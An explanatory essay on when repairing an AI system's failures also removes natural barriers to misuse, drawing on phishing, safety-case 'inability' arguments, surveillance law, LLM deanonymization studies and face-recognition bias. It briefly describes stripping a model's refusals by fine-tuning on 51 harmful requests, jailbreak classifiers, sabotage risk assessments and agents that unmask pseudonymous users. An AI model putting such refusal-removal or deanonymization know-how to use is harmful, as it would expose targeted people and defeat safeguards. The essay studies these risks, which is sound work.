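# When fixing a model's failure also removes a natural barrier to its misuse

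## What it means for a failure to limit misuse

Some failures of AI systems make the systems harder to use for harm. A stalker cannot track someone with a camera that fails to identify their face. A hacker has to closely supervise a hacking agent (an AI system that carries out an attack over many steps by using tools) if it makes up passwords. Engineers normally treat such failures as defects and repair them, which helps stalkers and hackers as well as other users. People who work on AI safety therefore face the awkward question of when, if ever, to leave a failure unrepaired.

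Phishing is the most familiar case. A phishing email poses as a message from a bank or an employer to get the reader to click a link or hand over a password. Bad spelling and odd grammar used to give many of these emails away. In January 2024 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) wrote in *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* that generative AI could already produce convincing phishing messages without those mistakes. That December the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, IC3 (2024), warned that foreign criminals were using AI translation to avoid such mistakes in messages to Americans. AI companies had wanted models that wrote well in many languages, and the same ability helped criminals write more fluent phishing emails.

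It is harder to say how much clumsy language had limited phishing. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*, sent emails to 101 volunteers who thought they had signed up for targeted marketing. Ordinary phishing emails got 12% of recipients to click, while emails by human experts and emails by an automated tool each got 54%. The tool used models from 2024, mainly OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But it also searched the web for each target and tailored the email to what it found, so fluency alone probably explains only part of the gap. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) also suggests that personalisation matters. Among 35 AI-written emails, readers tended to find the better personalised ones less suspicious (a rank correlation of −0.49). Language models made phishing easier both by writing fluently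 and by reducing the work of researching each victim.

People who receive phishing emails still have defences. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Ask a security trainer* says the core precautions still apply, and when Heiding and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 381 emails, it detected phishing with 97% accuracy and no false alarms.

### Natural barriers, safeguards and friction

A natural barrier is a failure or cost that makes a harmful use harder, slower or more expensive, even though nobody designed it as protection. A safeguard is a protection that somebody added on purpose, such as training a model to refuse certain requests, filtering its answers, or checking who holds an account.

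A measure from Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, helps to keep the two apart. They gave Llama 3 models of different sizes (Meta's models, which anyone can download and modify) multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, and measured separately how often the models complied with dangerous requests. Then they multiplied the results:

effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance

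A natural barrier keeps accuracy low, while a refusal safeguard keeps compliance low. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a small model answers 30% of the questions correctly and a large one 80%, and that each complies with one dangerous request in ten. Multiplying accuracy by compliance gives scores of 0.03 and 0.08, so both models look fairly safe. If someone removes the refusals and both models always comply, the scores rise to 0.30 and 0.80. Dombrowski and colleagues removed refusals, in one version by further training on just 51 harmful requests with compliant answers, and found that the gap between guarded and stripped models widened with size. Doing well on a multiple-choice test is far from producing a working weapon, but the example shows why preventing misuse depends more on safeguards as models become more capable.

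Safeguards have the advantage that developers can target them at particular uses. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reported that in August 2026 Anthropic cut the biology blocks on its public model Claude Fable 5 by about 85%, because they were catching too many harmless requests, but kept blocking dual-use work such as virology and toxicology. Nobody can adjust a natural barrier in this way. A model that writes bad English is as little use to an immigrant writing to a landlord as it is to a fraudster. Nobody maintains a natural barrier either, so it can disappear without anyone deciding to remove it.

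Most natural barriers work through friction. The time, money, skill or risk that a use demands deters some people without making the use impossible. Heiding and colleagues cite an earlier simulation in which phishing paid so badly that only very risk-seeking people would take it up. They estimate that automation makes large campaigns up to 50 times more profitable. Human experts could already write emails that fooled half their readers, but AI made it cheaper to target thousands of people this way.

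Uplift is how much more a person can do with the system than with the other means available, so it depends on the baseline as well as the system. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic's investigators look for it in the speed, scale and depth of an operation. For phishing and similar tricks, the NCSC expected the largest uplift among the least skilled attackers, who started from a low base, and a smaller one among state hackers. For the harder job of moving from machine to machine inside a network, it expected novices to gain nothing. By September 2026, Anthropic's investigators thought AI had "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between state teams and lone operators, though they based this on their most notable cases, which they describe as untypical. A model's failure also gives no protection against a person who has a better tool available.

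### Three kinds of repair

A repair is any change that removes a failure, including one made for another reason. It can make a system more capable, make its safeguards harder to break, or make it follow its operators more faithfully. These changes affect misuse quite differently, but arguments about "fixing" models often fail to distinguish them.

Fixes that improve a model's abilities remove natural barriers to misuse most directly, because anyone with access to the model can use its better writing, factual recall and planning.

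Repairing a safeguard, by contrast, makes misuse harder. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to answer a request that its developer meant it to refuse. After one jailbreak technique for Claude Fable 5 prompted US export controls, Anthropic added a classifier, a filter that screens for such attempts. Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. This is a clear improvement against that technique, but only weak evidence that the classifier would block new ones.

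Fixes that make a model follow instructions more reliably are the hardest to classify. A model that drops half its instructions is less useful to everyone, including people with harmful aims. Whether the fix reduces harm therefore depends largely on who is giving the instructions.

In practice, a developer can rarely address these failures one at a time. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers two configurations of the same model. Fable has strict safeguards and is open to the public, while Mythos has looser safeguards and is open to vetted users. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was more capable than its predecessor on most tests, and less likely than previous models to ignore explicit constraints or falsely claim to have finished a task. But it cooperated with human misuse somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5, another recent model. A safety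 researcher who wanted to keep one failure and fix the rest would have to separate changes that arrive together in a single release.

### Failures that block and failures that misfire

Failures also differ in whether they stop a harmful attempt or redirect it. A blocking failure stops the attempt, as when someone notices the mangled grammar in a scam email and deletes it without sending money. A misfiring failure lets the attempt go ahead but moves the harm to someone the user didn't mean to target. For example, when face recognition software mistakes one person for another, police who trust the software arrest and jail the wrong person.

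A little algebra shows why the difference matters. Suppose people make N attempts at some harmful use. The failure blocks a share b of them and makes a share m misfire, and the rest succeed. Each success does harm H and each misfire does harm W, mostly to people whom nobody was aiming at. The total harm is then

N × [(1 − b − m) × H + m × W]

If a repair makes every attempt succeed, the total becomes N × H, so the repair adds

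N × [b × H + m × (H − W)]

The term containing b is never negative, because removing a block increases the harm from misuse. The term containing m can have either sign. If a misfire does as much harm as a success, the misfires gave no net protection. If it does more, fixing them reduces the total harm, even though the tool now works better for the person misusing it.

Adding up the harms ignores who bears them, and it may matter a lot that the misfires keep affecting the same group. It also ignores that the number of attempts will change. People may avoid a tool they know is unreliable, in which case even a failure that misfires discourages some misuse, and fixing the tool brings them back. But they will avoid it only if they notice the misfires and mind them. A police force that never learns it arrested the wrong person has no reason to stop using the software.

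The same failure can also block one user and lead to an accident for another. Before releasing the 5.1 models, Anthropic had experts and non-experts try to plan biological and chemical attacks, generally with an earlier version that lacked the usual refusals. Reviewers found quantities that were wrong by a factor of ten or more and dose figures that were guesses. Users who knew how to challenge the model tended to catch such errors, while others tended to carry them forward. A wrong figure therefore delays an expert by an afternoon, but it might end a novice's project or lead to an accident that hurts the novice and the neighbours. Because of that risk, not every error in a dangerous answer should count as protection.

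### The inability argument

Developers already count on failures for protection in formal safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe in the setting where its developer wants to use it. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes several such arguments. The simplest is the inability argument, which holds that the system is safe to release because it cannot do the harmful thing. The paper uses the analogy of explaining why a robber will not steal a diamond. In an inability argument the robber is an infant, while in a control argument the robber could steal the diamond but is in jail. In the terms used here, an inability argument can rest on natural barriers alone, while a control argument needs safeguards.

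To argue that a system is unable to cause a catastrophe, developers first have a red team, meaning testers who play the part of attackers, list the ways somebody could cause one with the unrestricted system. The team then designs harmless "proxy tasks", such as answering questions about weapons development, that the system would have to manage before it could carry out any of the listed attacks. Developers train the system on human demonstrations of these tasks to bring out any ability that ordinary prompting misses. If it still fails, they can call it unable, provided that the training does bring out hidden abilities and the red team was about as resourceful as real attackers. They must also show that the system will stay unable for as long as it is in use, even as it learns or people modify it.

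A repair can break that last condition. The tests describe only the system the testers had, and a later improvement, perhaps one unrelated to weapons, can make the results out of date. As a partial answer, Clymer and colleagues suggest that developers build in a margin of safety by showing that the system also fails at much easier versions of the dangerous task. They think inability can be a very strong argument for weak systems but becomes much less useful as systems improve, because a system able to automate half of all cognitive work (weighted by economic value) would probably have some of the dangerous abilities too. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) likewise predicts that early safety cases will rest on inability and that later ones will need something else.

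By 2026 Anthropic was using both sorts of argument for the same model. Its lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons concerns significant help to people with basic technical training in making a known type of weapon. Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as having that ability and relies on classifiers, access controls and other safeguards. The higher threshold concerns novel weapons, and a model crosses it if it can replace the few specialists such a project would need. Anthropic judges that Mythos 5.1 falls short of the higher threshold because of these failures: weak novel ideas, poor strategic judgement, poor technical calibration, and mistakes that take real expertise to catch.

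A developer would like to fix every item on that list for the sake of chemists and doctors. Enough progress on them would void the inability argument, even if nobody had worked on biology specifically. The margin is also hard to judge. Biologists on the red team gave the model a median score of 2 out of 4 for uplift, and no expert has yet rated a model as equal to a world-leading specialist. But when Anthropic had teams use the model to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease, graders could not reliably tell the generalists' plans from the specialists'. Anthropic acknowledges some uncertainty about its judgement and has restricted dual-use biology research anyway, so it does not rely on the inability argument alone.

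The same reasoning appears in assessments of risks other than weapons. In its *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, which concerns harm by the model itself, Anthropic relied partly on the model's limited ability to carry out complex long-term plans. Outside reviewers can also find a developer's case for low risk inadequate. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, concluded in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic had not adequately supported its February 2026 argument that its models posed very little catastrophic risk through automating research.

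### What leaving a failure alone can mean

A proposal to leave a failure alone could mean any of four things, and they ask for sacrifices from different people.

The mildest option is not to work on fixing the failure. A researcher can pick another problem, which is easy and needs nobody's permission. But others can still fix the failure, and general progress in models removes a failure like clumsy prose even if nobody is working on it.

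A researcher who has found a repair can decline to publish it. This keeps the barrier to misuse in place until someone else finds the same repair, but in the meantime people with good uses for it go without.

A developer can build the repaired system and not release it, or release it only to some people. Under tiered access, vetted users get a capability while the public gets a weaker or more guarded version. The November 2026 models in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) work this way. They share the same underlying model, and organisations doing biomedical or security research can apply for the less guarded version. But once the capable model exists, the natural barrier is gone, and protection depends on the vetting, the safeguards and the company's ability to prevent theft of the model's files.

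Finally, a developer can keep an ability out by design, such as by leaving a dangerous subject out of the training data. Strictly speaking, this is a safeguard, because someone chose it. But in the formula from Dombrowski and colleagues, it lowers accuracy without changing compliance, so someone who jailbreaks the model gains much less. The limit isn't permanent. Clymer and colleagues point out that other people can train new abilities into a model once its developer has released it openly.

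None of the four was ever a realistic option for phishing. Fluent writing is most of what people want from a language model, and a model that couldn't write a convincing fake email from a bank would also be of little use to the bank for writing real ones.

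## How cost and effort protected privacy before computers

Nobody found a workable way to keep phishing emails clumsily written, but American courts have had somewhat more success with a similar problem, which they have dealt with for much longer. Through most of the twentieth century, people's past arrests and daily movements stayed private mainly because finding them out took so much work. Databases and tracking devices then made this information easy to get, and judges had to decide whether people had lost a protection that the law should restore.

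### Practical obscurity

The first major ruling was about rap sheets, the FBI's summaries of people's arrests, charges, convictions and prison terms. The FBI compiled them from information sent in by local, state and federal agencies, and they covered about 24 million people, according to Middle Tennessee State University. A CBS News correspondent and the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press asked for the rap sheets of the Medico brothers, whose business state investigators had linked to organized crime figures. The committee says the FBI released the files of the brothers who had died but refused to release the file of Charles, the only one still alive.

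In *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee* (1989), the Supreme Court ruled that the FBI could withhold a person's rap sheet. The U.S. Department of Justice, in *Reporters Committee Decided Broadly* (1989), called the unanimous ruling a "strikingly broad victory". Much of what a rap sheet contains is public somewhere, in a court file or a police log, and a reporter could in principle have visited every courthouse in the country to collect it. But the Court held that records scattered like this were "practically obscure". Schulz, in *U.S. Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press*, explains that details can be so hard to find that a person has a privacy interest in keeping the collection undisclosed, even if each item is public.

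By 1989 the natural barrier had already gone, since the FBI had the finished summary and could have mailed a copy. The Court replaced that barrier with a safeguard, a legal rule. The rule hindered journalists, who had wanted to know whether the Medicos' company won defence contracts through a corrupt congressman. The Court gave that question little weight because it counted the public interest only where a document showed what the government itself was doing.

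### The price of following a car

In 1983 the Supreme Court held that people have no reasonable expectation of privacy in their movements on public roads. The police in that case had followed a radio beeper. *United States v. Jones* (2012) raised the question of whether the same principle applied to GPS tracking, after police attached a tracker to a suspect's car and recorded its movements for 28 days.

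All nine justices agreed that this was a search under the Fourth Amendment, which limits government searches. Five reasoned that police had trespassed by attaching the device. Justice Samuel Alito, writing for himself and three others, objected instead to the four weeks of tracking. Alito wrote that before computers, the greatest protections of privacy were "neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical". Tailing a car for a month would have taken a large team, several vehicles and perhaps aircraft, so police would have done it only in an unusually important case. Justice Sonia Sotomayor joined the majority but agreed with Alito about long-term tracking, so five justices shared that view.

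Alito gave no figures, and said only that the police had crossed the line some time before the four weeks were up. Bankston and Soltani (2014), in *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance*, supplied the figures. They estimated what federal agents would spend on wages, fuel and service fees, leaving out equipment and the time needed to study the results. These are their averages for 28 days of continuous tracking:

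| Method | Cost per hour | Total for 28 days |
|---|---|---|
| One agent on foot | $50 | $33,600 |
| Five agents on foot, covertly | $250 | $168,000 |
| One car with two agents | $105 | $70,560 |
| Five cars, covertly | $275 | $184,800 |
| One car following a radio beeper | $105.30 | $70,760 |
| One car with a device that imitates a phone mast | $105 | $70,560 |
| GPS tracker | $0.36 | $240 |
| Location data from the phone company | $0.04 to $4.17 | $30 to $2,800 |

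Following a target with five cars costs $275 an hour, with five agents at $50 each and $25 to run the cars. Over 28 days, or 672 hours, that comes to $184,800. The GPS tracker costs $240 for the same period, with $200 for two agents to spend an hour fitting it and two to spend an hour removing it, and $40 for the monthly service fee. The cars therefore cost 770 times as much. The beeper had cut the cost of covert pursuit only by a factor of about 2.6, because two agents still had to drive behind the target.

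Bankston and Soltani propose, as a rule of thumb, that courts treat the use of a new technique as a search if it is at least ten times cheaper than the old one. This fits the two rulings, since the Court had allowed the beeper on public roads and objected to GPS. Bankston and Soltani admit that the factor of ten is somewhat arbitrary. Their rule is also stricter than Alito's position, which accepted short-term tracking. On their figures, GPS becomes ten times cheaper than a beeper after about 21 hours. Because they compare each technique with the generation before it, two successive fivefold price cuts could make tracking 25 times cheaper without triggering the rule.

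The Court used the reasoning about cost, though not the arithmetic, in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Investigators had obtained 127 days of phone location records for a robbery suspect without a warrant. By five votes to four, the Court held that acquiring seven days or more of such records is a search. Chief Justice John Roberts stressed that phone tracking is cheap and easy compared with older methods, and that the records reach into the past. Police could not have gone back to tail a man they hadn't yet suspected, whatever their budget. Alito dissented this time, largely on the grounds that the investigators had used a court order to get business records from phone companies and had not searched anything that belonged to Carpenter.

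### Costs that work like rights

*Structural Rights in Privacy* (Surden, 2007) provides the theory behind Bankston and Soltani's estimates. Surden starts from a standard legal definition, under which a person has a right against some conduct when others have a duty to refrain from it. A high enough cost also makes others refrain. So when a society leaves an intrusion unregulated because hardly anyone could afford it, the cost takes the place of a law, and people have something close to an unwritten right.

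Some of these obstacles are deliberate, such as a fence around a field. Others are by-products of the technology of the day. Surden calls these latent structural constraints, and they are the legal counterpart of natural barriers. For example, to find Social Security numbers and bank details in paper court files, someone had to travel to a records office, request the files from a clerk and read thousands of pages. Few people did this, so legislators had little reason to forbid it. When courts put searchable documents online, the protection disappeared. Surden calls this a "rights-shift" and compares it to the repeal of a privacy law, except that no legislature voted for it.

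If Surden is right, we can infer little from the absence of a law about what a society wanted to permit, because legislators may never have had to consider the question. People who ask for a rule after the cost and effort have fallen can then fairly say that they want to keep an old protection, which may be easier to argue for than a new one. Surden would like policymakers to anticipate this loss by asking where a new technology will reduce cost or effort, and what unwanted conduct that cost or effort now prevents.

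But the new rule will often be weaker than the cost it replaces, because a prohibitive cost stops people beforehand, while a law mostly threatens a penalty afterwards if they are caught. The Fourth Amendment also binds only the government, so *Jones* and *Carpenter* don't protect anyone from a stalker with a GPS tracker.

### Adding cost on purpose

A company or a government can also deliberately put back the time or effort a task once took. *Desirable Inefficiency* (Ohm and Frankle, 2018) collects cases where engineers did this. The stock exchange IEX sends all trading messages through a 38-mile coil of fibre-optic cable, which delays them by 350 microseconds and reduces the advantage of high-speed traders. An iPhone allows four wrong passcodes without a delay, then imposes waits that grow from one minute after the fifth to an hour after the ninth. These waits barely affect a forgetful owner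 but prevent a thief from trying every code.

Ohm and Frankle want regulators to use the same trick for privacy, and present it as a way to carry out Surden's advice. In what they call a "server on Mars", a service has to wait several minutes before answering, as if its computer were on another planet. For instance, Europeans can ask Google to remove outdated results about them. Google could instead delay such a result by four minutes, so that a casual searcher would miss it but a patient researcher would still see it. Regulators could adjust the delay as they learned more, which they can't do with a plain ban.

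Ohm and Frankle acknowledge that deliberate friction wastes effort. They cite an estimate that people spend 150,000 hours a day on captchas, the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. Friction also works only where somebody can impose it. Google can delay its own search results, but nobody can slow down a program that a stranger runs on their own computer.

### Who gets past the barrier

There are good reasons not to rely on friction at all. Surden concedes that it is over-inclusive, since the labour of searching paper files obstructed historians and journalists as well as identity thieves. It is also arbitrary, because how much privacy people had in 1980 depended on wages and filing systems, and there is no reason to suppose that these produced the right amount. Worst of all, cost is the weakest barrier against those with the most money. The FBI could always find five cars to follow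 someone it badly wanted to watch, while an ordinary person with a good reason to trace someone could not.

Defenders of friction can accept most of this and still point to the effect of scale. When the Court decided *Jones*, the FBI had about 3,000 GPS trackers in use. Following that many people covertly by car for four weeks would have cost about $554 million, compared with $720,000 using GPS. Bankston and Soltani calculate that it would also have taken 15,000 agents, when the FBI had 13,785. That figure assumes agents work around the clock; if they worked 50 hours a week, the job would need more than 50,000. The cost forced the police to choose their targets, which protected nearly everyone else. Ohm and Frankle discuss an old anti-spam proposal with a similar logic, in which a computer must solve a small puzzle for each email it sends. Someone who writes thirty emails a day would hardly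 notice, but a spammer sending millions would lose money.

This is a strong reply when the harm comes from doing something to everybody. It is much weaker when someone wants to find a particular person, because an obsessive former partner, for example, will spend the hours it takes.

Surden answers the charge of arbitrariness with a principle of "least constraint," under which lawmakers, once a cost has fallen, should restrict only the conduct they know to be harmful and leave the new beneficial uses alone. This is surely better than recreating the old cost for everyone, provided somebody can tell harmful uses from beneficial ones and enforce the restriction.

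### The cost of naming a stranger in 2026

Effort was also the main protection for people who post online under a false name. A skilled investigator could often identify them from the jobs, towns and hobbies they mentioned, but seldom had a reason to spend hours on it. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) measured how far language models have reduced that effort. They chose 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. They then removed the names and links and had an AI agent try to identify the users by searching the web. The agent correctly named 67% of them, and 90% of the names it gave were right. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4, so a correct identification cost roughly $1.50 to $6. Following one car for four weeks costs as much as running the agent on at least 46,000 people.

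The change from older software is just as large. Lermen and colleagues took 987 LinkedIn profiles and searched for the matching accounts among about 89,000 Hacker News users. With the threshold set so that 99% of the proposed matches were right, their method found 45.1% of the matching accounts, while a method adapted from earlier research on film ratings found 0.1%.

Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that these were fairly easy targets, since people who link to LinkedIn aren't hiding. The method did much worse with less information. When they split Reddit users' film discussions into two artificial accounts and tried to rejoin them, it matched only 2.8% of the pairs at the same 99% standard. At a looser standard of 90%, it matched 3.1% of users who had mentioned just one film in both halves, and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

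Tests on records that someone had actually tried to anonymise have had mixed results. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities (2026)* shows that a model may need little information. In one case, an agent matched an interviewee's research philosophy to nearly identical wording on a public scholar profile. Lermen and colleagues think they correctly identified nine of 33 scientists in redacted interviews that Anthropic had published. But Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, examined all 1,250 interviews in the wider collection, most of them with people in other jobs, and could verify only 43 matches, or 3.4%.

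Nobody has a full list of the right answers for those interviews, so Wen and Li also built 822 artificial interviews around real people who had introduced themselves publicly on Reddit. The five best set-ups each identified 47% to 48% of these people, taking between 41 and 258 seconds per person on average. Models have improved quickly. On a sample of 143 interviews where at least one model could identify the person, GPT-4.1 Mini, from April 2025, identified 42%, and GPT-5.6 Terra, from July 2026, identified 95% at its highest reasoning setting. GPT-4.1 Mini is a small model, so this comparison probably exaggerates the trend.

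Standard software for masking names and places helped little, and at least one model still identified 85.3% of the sample. Instructing the models to protect privacy cut their average success from 75.1% to 21.6%, but someone trying to unmask a person would be unlikely to include that instruction. Two of the five best set-ups also used open-weight models, which people can download and run without a company's safeguards. Lermen and colleagues doubt that companies could block such attempts even on their own services, because the work consists of summarising, searching and ranking, all of which look harmless. For the same reason, a developer could hardly have withheld the ability without also removing much of what people use the models for.

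Lermen and colleagues conclude that practical obscurity no longer protects people who post under pseudonyms. That seems right for anyone who has left plenty of public traces. The 3.4% figure suggests that many others still have some protection, but increasingly because there is little to find about them rather than because searching takes effort. The models' remaining mistakes are not much comfort either, because a harasser who believed a wrong answer would go after someone with no connection to the case. Wen and Li found that when the right person was in the search results and a model still missed them, it named a specific wrong person 81.6% of the time.

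## Face recognition that works worse on darker skin

Face recognition software can identify a stranger from a photograph, but it has long made more mistakes on people with darker skin. Most critics wanted developers to fix this. A few Black writers argued for leaving it alone, because they expected police to be the main users of a better system and Black people its main targets. In effect, they saw the failure as a natural barrier to misuse. Whether they were right depends mostly on which of two errors the software makes.

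### How software matches a face

Developers build a face recognition system by training a neural network on a large collection of photographs. Training adjusts the network until it usually gives a high similarity score to two pictures of the same person and a low score to pictures of two different people. The network can then compare faces it wasn't trained on. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* distinguishes verification from identification. Verification compares one face with one other, as when a border officer checks a traveller against a passport photo. Identification compares one face with every face in a database, which might hold mugshots, driving licence photos or pictures from the internet.

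In both tasks the operator sets a threshold, and the system declares a match when the score reaches it. A false match links pictures of two different people, while a false non-match is a failure to link two pictures of the same person. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but increases false non-matches. In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union tested Amazon's Rekognition software at its default threshold of 80%, and the software falsely matched 28 members of Congress to other people's mugshots. Amazon replied that its documentation recommended a threshold of 99% for police work.

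The size of the database matters too, because every added face is another chance of a false match. Britain's national measurement institute, the National Physical Laboratory, tested software that checks passers-by against a police watchlist (*Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition*, 2026). With 1,800 faces on the list, about one passer-by in 57,000 would set off a false alert. With 18,000 faces, it would be one in 5,700. The system recognised 89% of wanted people in both cases.

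One threshold can also affect two groups differently. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs large public tests of this software. Its *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) includes a toy example in which one algorithm, at a single threshold, produces more false matches and fewer false non-matches for one group than for another. This happens if the network tends to give higher scores to any two faces from that group. Its members then set off more false alarms and are easier to find. The system usually can't correct for this by changing the threshold, because it can't adjust it to whoever is in the picture.

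The two errors have different causes. According to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, false non-matches depend heavily on photo quality, and poor lighting can make them more common for dark-skinned people. False matches happen even with excellent photos, and they can become more common for a group when the training data contained too few of its members for the network to learn to tell them apart.

### A worked example

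Suppose a police camera scans 50,000 people from each of two groups, none of whom is on the watchlist. In the first group the system wrongly matches one person in 10,000 to somebody on the list, which gives 5 false alerts. In the second group the rate is ten times higher, which gives 50. Suppose also that 100 wanted people from each group walk past, and the system spots 95 in the first group and 94 in the second.

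The failure barely helps wanted people in the second group avoid detection. Their chance of being missed is 6%, compared with 5% in the first group, while everyone else in the second group is ten times as likely to set off a false alert. In the second group, 50 out of 144 alerts (35%) are wrong, compared with 5 out of 100 in the first. Real crowds would probably contain fewer wanted people, which would raise the share of false alerts in both groups. With only ten wanted people in each group, about a third of the alerts would be wrong in the first group and about five in six in the second.

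Some critics of the police regard a correct match as a harm too. On that view, one more wanted person in the second group escapes, but the group gets 45 extra false alerts, so the failure protects the group only if a correct match does more than 45 times as much harm as a false alert. That could be true if a false alert means half an hour of questioning on the street and a correct one leads to years in prison. It is much less plausible if false alerts also put people in jail. If the system instead finds more of the wanted people in the second group, as in NIST's toy case, the group is simply worse off by these critics' measure, because it gets more correct matches as well as more false alerts.

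### What the tests have found

The most famous early study of the problem, the master's thesis *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini 2017), evaluated programs that guess whether a face is male or female, not programs that identify people. As the Federation of American Scientists recounts, the influential 2018 paper of the same name showed that such programs did much worse on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. Microsoft then quickly improved its program by balancing the training data. Publishing the failure helped to end it, which makes it hard to rely on such a failure lasting.

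Some early evidence also suggested that systems missed Black people more often. *The Flawed Claims About Bias in Facial Recognition* (Baker, 2022) cites a 2012 study in which the best commercial systems correctly matched about 94.5% of photos of men, white people or the middle-aged, but 88.7% of photos of Black people. Missing Black people about twice as often gave them some protection from being recognised, although the systems still usually recognised them.

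By the end of the decade, attention had moved to false matches. In 2019 NIST published tests that used 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. According to ID Tech Wire, the tests covered 189 algorithms from 99 developers, and some algorithms were up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men. In database searches, African American women were the most likely to get a false match. But some highly accurate search algorithms had no detectable gap in false matches, according to a NIST summary that Explore AI Ethics (2019) reproduces.

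More recent NIST results show the same pattern in stronger systems. The Federation of American Scientists reports that false match rates vary enormously between groups, while false non-match rates vary relatively little. In March 2025, the false match rate of the ten best algorithms for comparing two faces was on average about 23 times higher for West Africans than for Eastern Europeans, and 4.6 times higher for women than for men. For the best algorithm, the largest gap was between West African women over 65, with about one false match in 50, and Eastern European men aged 35 to 50, with about one in 15,000.

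These ratios are uncertain because small groups give noisy estimates, and dividing one noisy estimate by another makes the noise worse. A wrong name on a visa photo also produces an apparent false match, and such mistakes may be more common in some countries. The chief scientist of one leading company told the Federation that the racial gap in practice is a factor of about 1.5. That is much smaller than NIST's figure, but the company sells the software.

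Darker skin isn't the whole explanation either. In NIST's search tests, one algorithm produced about 200 times as many false matches for East Asian women as for Eastern European women, and about 19 times as many for West African women. The test database held more than three times as many East Asian women as Eastern European women, which gave the algorithm more chances to make a false match. But it held fewer than half as many West African women as Eastern European women, so the make-up of the database can't explain why West African women had more false matches.

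Overall accuracy has improved, and NIST has found over several decades that errors roughly halve every two years. Searching 1.6 million mugshots, the best system in early 2025 missed about one person in 2,000 who was in the database, and falsely matched about one in 300 who wasn't. But the best system at matching mugshots, which misses about one person in 500, misses about one in 30 when matching a picture from a self-service kiosk to a visa photo. Security camera pictures are often much worse than kiosk pictures.

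### The British police tests

British police forces search about 19 million custody photos in the Police National Database with software from the German company Cognitec. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) tested that software on pictures of 401 volunteers mixed with about 180,000 custody photos. At a threshold of 0.8, searches for people who weren't in the database returned a false match for 0.04% of white subjects, 4.0% of Asian subjects and 5.5% of Black subjects. The rate was 0.4% for Black men and 9.9% for Black women.

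The laboratory also tested the algorithm that the government has bought as a replacement, from the French company Idemia. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) used the same volunteers. At thresholds strict enough to remove all false matches, the two systems found these shares of the people who were in the database:

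| System and threshold | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitec, 0.9 | 91% | 98% | 87% |
| Idemia, 3,500 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Idemia, 7,727 | 95.2% | 97.4% | 92.5% |

The first row is the best modern evidence that the failure can protect people from being identified. With the threshold at 0.9, Cognitec's software missed 13% of Black subjects and 9% of white ones, and made no false matches. Police don't appear to use that setting. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) reports that the software found more than 99% of subjects at the operational setting, which is only possible on these pictures at a lower threshold. With Idemia's software, the protection disappears unless someone sets the threshold much higher than necessary. The volunteers' pictures were mostly good, so both systems would probably do worse on footage from a shop or a doorbell.

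Live cameras, which scan passing crowds, have produced the opposite result. In the laboratory's 2026 test, Corsight's software recognised Black men most often, at 94%, and white men least often, at 86%. That difference could have been due to chance, but in the same month a Cambridge University study of Essex Police's cameras found a statistically significant difference in the same direction. Computer Weekly quotes Matt Bland, a criminologist on the study, as saying that an offender who passes cameras set up as they were in Essex is more likely to be identified if they are Black.

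A face recognition system can be biased against a group by recognising its members too well, so bias won't necessarily hide Black people from the police.

### The case for leaving the failure alone

In *Against Black Inclusion in Facial Recognition*, the programmer Hassein (2017) agreed that software's frequent failure to detect Black faces was unfair, but asked who would gain from fixing it. At the time, police face recognition databases covered half of American adults, and police in Baltimore had used the technology to identify people who took part in the uprising after Freddie Gray's death. Hassein, who wants to abolish police and prisons, argued that police would never use face recognition to hold themselves accountable or to help Black people. If so, Black people had no reason to help the software recognize them better, and they might gain "some temporary advantages" while it still recognized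 them poorly.

Those words are cautious, and Hassein didn't rely on the failure alone. In the essay, Hassein also suggests demanding a ban on police use of the technology and developing ways to trick it, such as glasses that hide the wearer's face from cameras. But Hassein mainly asks Black engineers not to work on the repair, and their refusal would do little to delay a company with its own staff and photographs.

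In 2019 Zoé Samudzi made a similar argument in the Daily Beast article *Bots Are Terrible at Recognizing Black Faces. Let's Keep it That Way*. Samudzi answered the objection that better software would mean fewer wrongful arrests. American police, Samudzi wrote, already arrest Black people for "fitting the description", in a prison system that exists less to catch the right people than to supply cheap labour. A more accurate tool wouldn't reform that system, but it would make surveillance more effective.

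Google reportedly targeted people with dark skin to collect images of their faces and improve its facial recognition software. The campaigner Malkia Cyril criticized this approach in a comment to The Guardian that appears in MediaJustice's *Google reportedly targeted people with dark skin to improve facial recognition*. Cyril agreed that such systems disproportionately misidentify Black and brown faces but said that "the goal should not be to improve the accuracy". Cyril thought greater accuracy would make the technology easier to use against Black people, undocumented people, and Arab, Muslim and South Asian communities.

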